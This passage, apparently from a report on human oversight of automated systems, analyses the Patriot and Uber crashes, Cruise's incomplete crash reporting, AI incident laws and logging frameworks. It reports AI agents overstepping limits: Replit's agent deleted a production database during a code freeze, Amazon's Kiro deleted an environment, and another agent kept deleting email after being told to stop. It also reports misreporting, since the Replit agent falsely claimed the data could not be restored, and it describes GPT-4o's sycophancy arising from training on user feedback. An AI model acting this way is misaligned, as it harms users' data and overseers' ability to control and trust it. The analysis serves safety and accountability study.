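Hawley argues that the Army's trust in Patriot began with the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

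Like the Babcock & Wilcox memo, the paper shows that a warning was available, but not that the Army should have known when and where the harm would occur. Hawley says specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, but not how many or when.

The commanding general of the Army's air defence centre asked the laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect them to be, for the reason Bainbridge had given. He added that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require the crew to do.

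The crews' task was even harder because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew could not have worked this out from the system's performance in simulated missile attacks, where most of the targets are missiles.

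Yet Patriot also did its main job. The Board judged that it had intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or casualties. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve every step. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively removed them from combat, because there is often no time to ask. If more missiles had come, the restriction might have led to deaths on the ground.

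The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new displays, software and training. Hawley would agree about the training but doubts that control helps much without it. He wants crews to practise on hard cases until they know when to doubt the system. The Army has since taught operators how to question the system's classifications but has not made the courses much longer. Hawley reports that similar errors still occur when tests don't follow the script.

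Training also cannot make up for a design that is wrong for its setting. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. *Machine Failing* (2024) links military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, and includes the two shootdowns among its four cases. Hawley, writing as an insider, says the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements early but tests it thoroughly only when the design is nearly finished, when there is rarely time or money to rethink what the operators will have to do. Known faults can also persist. The identification system that failed on the Tornado had performed badly in many exercises, and the Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

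### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

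| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
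| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle", directly in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | The hold on braking continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends; an alarm sounds as the system begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
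| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers deliberately delayed hard braking because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that were not there. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked as hard as the limit allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash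 less severe. They relied on the driver for that, but her first alarm came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

A driver watching the road would not have needed the alarm. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start braking or steering, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

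This driver was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap of the route that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it.

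The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Her streaming account was active from 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the tedium of that trip cannot explain why she put the show on. Months of uneventful trips might explain why it seemed safe.

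### What Uber had decided beforehand

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road, and the person in the passenger seat recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made recording easier. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The second person could also shout a warning, and few drivers would have watched television with someone beside them.

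Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency, which solved the interference. The fix was feasible, though the delay it would have caused in 2017 is unknown.

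The third safeguard was a camera pointed at the driver. Uber's managers said they checked the recordings at random but could not document how often, and admitted that they usually looked only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the recordings of this driver, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

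Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Much of the evidence for this predates the crash, so hindsight bias is a less likely explanation for his judgment, even though he made it 20 months later. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, and drivers said they met them routinely. The company knew some of its drivers used their phones. It also relied on the driver in emergencies that its software could not handle.

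Uber's safety record was almost worthless as evidence about fatal crashes, though managers might have drawn comfort from it. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, without a death. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so even a car ten times as dangerous as average would have had about a 94% chance of covering that distance without a death. The driver's own 73 safe trips were also almost worthless as evidence.

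### The probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the probable cause as the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment". It listed Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no background in safety management. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

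Only the driver faced criminal charges. Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The difference is partly one of purpose. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and it is easier to show that a person watched a screen than that a company's many reasonable-sounding decisions added up to an offence. The NTSB wants to prevent the next crash. It named the driver in its probable cause but addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state licensing officials and one to Uber. If the aim is prevention, it is odd to treat the driver's failure separately and rank it above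 the organisations' failures.

### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method of accident analysis that has no such ranking. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which treats safety as a problem of control. A regulator sets limits for a company, managers direct supervisors, supervisors direct drivers, and a driver controls a car. People at each level act on their understanding of what is happening below them, and they need feedback to keep it accurate. An accident shows that control failed somewhere, often because someone's understanding was wrong.

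The analyst first identifies the hazard and the limit that should have contained it. In Tempe, the limit was that a test car must not hit people. The analyst then maps who controlled whom and what feedback they received. For each level, the analyst asks what people there were responsible for, what they did, what they believed and why their action seemed right to them. Finally, the analyst looks across the levels for shared weaknesses, such as poor communication or eroded safeguards, and recommends changes. The table applies the central questions to the NTSB's findings.

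| Level | Responsible for | Apparent belief | Why the action seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Watching the road and taking over in an emergency | The car did not need constant watching | 73 trips on the route and no reprimand |
| Supervisors | Making sure drivers followed the rules | Reports would reveal the drivers who needed checking | Nobody had complained about her |
| Engineers | Making the car respond safely to hazards | An attentive driver would handle emergencies | False alarms could cause violent braking, and the two radars could interfere |
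| Uber's managers | Staffing the tests and assessing their risks | One person could watch the road and record events | The tablet simplified recording, and more cars could run |
| Arizona | Protecting people on its roads | A car with a person in it needed no special approval | Ordinary traffic law already applied to such a car |

The entries in the third column are partly guesswork. Uber explained some of its decisions to the NTSB, but only after the death, and the driver's account conflicted with the data. A full CAST analysis would involve interviewing people at every level.

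The table shows that every level relied on the driver. Engineers held back automatic braking because she would be watching, and managers removed her colleague because they believed she could do both jobs. Supervisors rarely checked that she was watching, and Arizona required little more than her presence. Each decision can be defended on its own, but together they left one person, doing a task that people do badly, as the only protection against a known weakness in the software. Nobody at Uber had the job of noticing this, because no one was solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

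CAST does not compare the reasons it collects. Worrying about false alarms is a better reason for an engineer's choice than a run of uneventful trips is for watching television, but CAST lists both in the same column. The analyst can also keep adding levels, up to the legislature or the investors, and the method has no rule for where to stop. Leveson deliberately accepts the lack of comparison because she thinks that looking for someone to blame makes investigators stop too soon. A court or an employer deciding what to do about a particular person needs a different method.

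### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often assign responsibility for an automated system's failure to a person who had limited control over the system. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and its reputation at that person's expense. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, puts the Uber driver and the operators of Three Mile Island in this position.

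The comparison is unfair to the operators, who were trying to protect the reactor, whereas the driver was not trying to do her job. She knew the rule against phones and could have braked at any moment, and an attentive person in her seat would probably have prevented the death. She had no control over the software's failure to alert her or the empty passenger seat, but she could still have watched the road. Elish's argument fails here to the extent that it depends on the person blamed being unable to do much better.

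The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits her description far better. He gave a sensible order, but its effect depended on a mode setting he had either not chosen or forgotten. The Army board proposed to reprimand him for failing to undo the result within moments.

The Uber driver would be less to blame if the driver had merely been daydreaming, because a company cannot rely on people to pay unbroken attention. But Herzberg might still have died in the same way, and Uber's decisions would have been just as bad, so the driver's misconduct does not excuse the company. Blaming one party more does not require blaming the other less. Working emergency brakes, a second employee or an attentive driver might each have saved Herzberg, and different people were responsible for the absence of each.

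Elish's argument holds up only as a point about who bore the consequences. Uber saved the wages of a second employee, while pedestrians who had never agreed to the test faced much of the added risk. After the fatal crash, the only person convicted was the operator, who had the least say in how the tests were run.

Uber's treatment of its other drivers supports this. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but of the 18 drivers it caught before the crash, it dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training. If Uber thought retraining was a suitable response to half of these violations, it had not regarded those violations as reckless. The law has reasons to punish conduct more severely when someone dies, but the retrained drivers may have acted no more safely than she did.

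Blaming the driver did not fully protect the technology from consequences. Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, Arizona suspended its permission to test, and the company closed its Tempe operation two months later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes applied only to Uber. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona with one person in the car and no plan for keeping that person attentive.

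## How AI incident reporting grew and what the reports leave out, 2020 to 2026

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost second by second because it had the car's data and could question Uber's staff. No comparable body investigates most AI failures. The public usually learns about them from journalists, and since 2020 several databases have collected the news stories. Legal duties to report came later, and some have yet to take effect. Neither the databases nor the legal reports contain much about the people who were supposed to oversee the systems.

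### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Its designers borrowed the idea of numbered entries from databases of aircraft accidents and software vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors accept near misses as well as alleged harms. AIAAIC, a separate repository, also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. In 2023 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor that scans news worldwide for AI incidents. The OECD calls an event that caused harm an "incident" and one that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

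Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used all three collections to study what happens after an AI failure. They took 9,705 entries, 7,027 of them from the OECD's monitor, and represented each by one news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions that each article said anyone took after the incident, such as withdrawing a feature or filing a lawsuit. It found at least one action in 6,902 of the entries and sorted the actions into 32 types.

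Investigations were the most common type, appearing in 43% of the classified AIID entries and 30% of those from the OECD. Actions by courts, police or regulators appeared in 33% to 45% of entries, depending on the database. Denial or avoidance by the responsible company appeared in only 3% to 4%. The researchers consider this an underestimate because the press rarely reports on a company's silence. They also warn that the press covers lawsuits and fines more readily than engineering fixes.

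The sorting seems reasonably reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. A second model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and rated 87% of them faithful. Most of the others dropped a hedge or an attribution, so a company's claim about what it had done could appear as fact. The researchers did not check whether any response happened, and an event listed in all three databases could be counted three times. An "investigation" in this data means that an article mentioned an inquiry, which may never have published findings.

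One AIID entry that Popchanovska and colleagues reproduce shows how little such a record can reveal about oversight. It relies on a Daily Mail article headlined "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos". The model extracted nine responses. YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels and stopped running ads on more than 3.5 million videos. It also said thousands of people would work around the clock to flag content.

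Those thousands of people are the only overseers in the list, and the statement is about what they would do next. A reviewer may have watched one of the disturbing videos earlier and approved it. If so, it would help to know what guidance the reviewer had and how many seconds they had for each video. Or perhaps nobody had reviewed any of the videos, and the fault lay in how YouTube chose what to send for review. The entry fits both explanations. The researchers extracted only responses made after the event, so their list would omit an earlier decision even if the article described one. The article may not have described one either, since reporters seldom see moderation queues and YouTube had little reason to show its own to the Daily Mail.

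### What the new laws require

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the definitions, categories and forms that regulators and independent groups use for AI incidents. They found inconsistencies at every stage and considered the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. The table combines their account of three laws with later information on when each applies.

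| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
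| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

The New York deadline and revenue threshold come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The European dates are later than those the AI Act originally set. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the only systems that Article 73 covers.

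California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. An earlier version of New York's law would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

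Under these definitions, a company whose staff wrongly dismiss an alert does not have to report the mistake unless one of the four events follows. Even then, SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's own internal use of the model. New York's law requires a similarly short statement. A developer could comply with either law without mentioning that a person could have stopped the system.

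Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could usefully look at how a company's staff handle alerts in general, but that is different from an account of one decision.

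The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. The European Commission's draft reporting form has questions about what went wrong "with the system" and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. It has no question about what the human overseers did, which is odd given that the Act requires human oversight.

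A separate European duty comes closer to covering oversight decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes a draft code of practice that commits developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reporting the chain of events that led to a serious incident, "as far as it is reconstructable". An approval or a dismissed alert would belong in that chain, although the passage mentions neither.

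The OECD's proposed reporting framework lists overreliance and human error among the possible causes of an incident. But a company that ticks "human error" states a conclusion without giving the evidence for it. After Three Mile Island, a utility could have ticked that box on such a form and left out the misleading indicator light.

Sidhu and colleagues also read the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and four clearly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. About half had a dedicated framework for responding to incidents. The companies' internal practices may be better or worse than their published policies.

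### What Cruise left out

A form that requires the right information does not guarantee an honest answer. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, which called for pulling over rather than an emergency stop, and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet.

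Overseers watched Cruise's fleet from a control room in Arizona. According to Fortune (2024), they received a three-second video of the crash, but the car had already begun to pull over by the time the video reached them. The Autopian quoted one remote assistant as saying, "You could see and hear the bumps," but could not tell whether anyone had time to intervene. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, argues that Cruise could have made its cars wait for an overseer's approval before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

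Cruise's staff did not yet know about the dragging when they issued their first press statement that night. By morning the company's leaders had discussed it, and more than 100 employees had heard about it, including some who were about to brief officials. The staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", expecting the officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not tell them what it showed. The staff later said that the video had played without trouble for the city's police, fire and transport departments, and that they had discussed the dragging fully with them.

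Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, are harder to excuse. NHTSA requires a report within a day of certain crashes and an update on the tenth day, and its form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 records that Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October both left out everything after the car's first stop. Cruise first reported the dragging on the form on 3 November. However, it had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, and NHTSA discovered the omission by watching it.

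California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. The next day Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" mentality. Leaders had been fixated on correcting early news stories that the taxi had caused the crash, and kept repeating the part of the account that favoured them.

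The firm's report records what people knew and decided far better than any form would have, but the firm interviewed no regulators and worked for Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a legal scholar's commentary, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. The investigators could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether those employees had looked at the photographs showing that the car had moved. They also could not establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles.

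In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding ten months earlier. The difference can be partly explained, since the firm based its finding largely on the meetings and the charge concerned the written report. Still, anyone who had relied on Cruise's own review would have judged the company's motives more favorably.

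Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years, and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. It offered the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. The CPUC asked in a ruling why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay that amount, the maximum. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and all were for bad reporting. Cruise dealt with the software separately, through a recall.

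The other consequences were much larger. Cruise paused its operations nationwide. The chief executive had already left when nine more people, including legal and safety leaders, left that December. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, traces GM's decision to close Cruise to the chain of events that began with the incomplete report.

### Recording what the agent did, and what the overseer did

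Cruise's regulators had a video to compare with the written account. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a log of what it read, wrote and did, which news-based databases almost never have. When a Korean chatbot made offensive remarks about minority groups, for example, AIID's classifiers could attribute them only to "distributional bias", a general label for skewed data. Ezell and colleagues designed their three-part 2025 framework to help investigators find more specific causes.

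System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training data, learning method, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The term does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

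The factors usually combine. Suppose an AI customer service agent gives someone generic advice because a request limit stopped it from opening their order history. An investigator who saw only the advice might blame the model, but the log would show the failed request, and raising the limit might be enough to fix the problem.

To make such findings possible, the framework asks developers to keep three sorts of record:

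- activity logs, with the agent's instructions, the outside information it received, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each
- documentation of the system, including what changed with each new version
- details of the tools the agent used, what it tried to do with them and any errors

Developers would put the model's version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log in the incident report, and keep the sensitive details for investigators. The logs may be deleted before investigators need them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. If a failure went unnoticed and the review began two months later, the evidence could be gone. The agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it does not always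 match how the model reached its answer.

The framework grew out of methods for analysing human error, including one from aviation that covers supervision as well as the pilot's own mistakes, but the framework has no category for the person supervising the agent. Logs would still show some of what that person did. If an agent waits for approval, the log would include the approval and its time, and a person who approves a long command after one second has probably not read it. But the log would not show what else was on the screen or why the person thought the command was safe.

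The framework's four steps for the agent would suit the overseer just as well. The table's second column follows the framework's proposals, and the third is a possible extension.

| Step | Record of the agent | Matching record of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The inputs it received | The request or alert as displayed, and what else needed attention |
| Understanding | Its written reasoning | A line on what the overseer believed, written at the time |
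| Deciding | The actions it planned | The options available, including stopping, and the reason for the choice |
| Acting | Its actions and any errors | When the overseer approved or stopped it, and whether the stop worked |

The reason written down at the time of the decision is the most valuable addition, because it avoids the distorted memories that Fischhoff found, but it would also be the most annoying to collect. People won't write a sentence about each of 200 approvals a day, and they will write defensively if they know an investigator may read their notes. A company could reasonably ask for a reason only when someone dismisses a serious alert, restarts a halted system or approves a launch.

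Sidhu and colleagues cover human decisions slightly more fully than the 2025 framework does. In their monitoring guidelines, they recommend that companies log deployment approvals and changes to oversight arrangements, and their report template includes fields for user behaviour, organisational context and gaps in governance. A reviewer could then learn that a manager approved a launch and when, but not what the manager had been told about the risks.

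### Short compulsory forms or long confidential ones

Companies cannot simply decline to fill in a short compulsory form. Fixed questions make their answers comparable, and a tight deadline gives the regulator an account while there is still evidence to check it against. Cruise could have said nothing under a voluntary scheme, but the form specifically required post-crash details, so the regulator could punish the company for omitting them. The regulator could prove the omission because it had asked for the video.

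The drawback is that companies tend to answer only the questions on the form, and may answer an open question such as "What is the likely cause?" with one vague sentence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have urged including near misses and minor harms. This would catch more warnings, but regulators would need staff to read the additional reports.

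One argument for long, confidential reports is that the useful evidence is in agents' logs, which companies will not publish because they are full of private conversations and commercial secrets. Confidentiality may also make overseers more candid, and it is why pilots report their mistakes to NASA. Bauranov wants makers of driverless cars to learn from one another's crashes, as the aviation industry does.

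Confidentiality is most useful when an individual has made an honest mistake, and less useful when a company is protecting its permit. It also stops outsiders from checking whether the account is complete. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that no secure system yet exists for sharing such material, and suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries. Full reporting of failures by either route would still not provide a catch rate, because calculating one also requires a count of the errors overseers stopped.

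The two kinds of report can be stages of one process. NHTSA already requires a first report within a day, another on the tenth day and updates when a company learns something new. Sidhu and colleagues propose a similar sequence for AI, with a shared number linking the reports and a way to mark facts such as dates as known, estimated or unknown. Regulators could keep the first report short and public, and collect logs and interviews confidentially later. To cover oversight decisions, the first report would need only one more question, about who could have stopped the system and what they had been told.

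## Launches and approvals that companies and users regretted, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of launch because the update flattered users. In May 2025 the company described the warning its staff had when they went ahead with the launch, which they could have stopped. Incident forms leave out this kind of detail.

Over the following months, several people regretted how much they had trusted AI agents. One agent deleted a customer's database, another was making changes when an Amazon service went down, and a third kept deleting a researcher's email after she told it to stop. The evidence comes mostly from social media posts, press reports and company statements, so the decisions behind these cases are harder to judge.

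### Good test results and an uneasy feeling

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

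The fault came from reinforcement learning, the part of training in which developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the effect of the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

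Before the launch, staff ran standard tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. They also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and they were worried about its tone and style. They did not mention sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

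OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague unease. It launched because the trial users had responded well, and later wrote of that decision, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call." The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

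OpenAI knew the outcome when it wrote that. It added that, looking back, the testers "were hinting at something important". Fischhoff found that remarks tend to look important once people know the outcome. OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they had felt uneasy about most of those updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

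The launch still looks like a mistake on the evidence OpenAI had that week. The A/B test measured whether users liked the responses, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass as easily as one that had become more helpful. The testers were better placed to tell the difference because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

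Waiting would also have done little harm. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, and nothing in its account suggests that this one was urgent. Staff could have spent a few days asking the testers what felt wrong and writing a test for it.

### The launch rules OpenAI changed

Under OpenAI's old rules, testers could raise concerns but had little power over launches. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

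The company said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also committed to explicitly approving the model's behaviour for each launch. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to offer some updates first to volunteers willing to give feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

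These rules make a tester's unease harder to override, but they do not specify how much unease is enough to block an update. A company that held back every update that seemed slightly off to someone would hold back some good ones.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good review of a service outage. The longer statement is a blameless review in that it names nobody. It also omits how many testers objected and who made the final decision, so readers cannot tell whether the person who launched the update had heard the testers' concerns directly or in a summary.

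### An instruction in capital letters

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with an AI coding agent made by Replit. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that Lemkin wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. The agent worked well enough for eight days, though Lemkin was starting to trust it less. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records of executives. In a post that The Stack reproduces, Lemkin complained that this had happened "during a code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

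Lemkin regretted relying on an instruction to restrain the agent. The model processes an instruction as text along with everything else and usually follows it, whereas ordinary software enforces a permission whatever the model produces. Lemkin had told the agent to leave things alone, but it could still delete the data.

Replit had made the more important decision earlier, when it released a product whose agent could reach live data while helping to develop an application. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted this. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", called this "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to Fortune (2025), it also improved its system for restoring data and added a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking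 live code. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, a postmortem.

Lemkin made a better decision after the deletion, when he did not take as final the agent's claim that he could not restore the database. He later found that he could, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he expressed surprise that "the rollback did work". An overseer who accepted the agent's claim might have given up on recoverable data.

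### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, which compared the newspaper's account with Amazon's, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve the problems without intervening. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources also said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and that nobody else had to approve the change.

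Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. Someone had set up a role's permissions incorrectly, which Amazon argued could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

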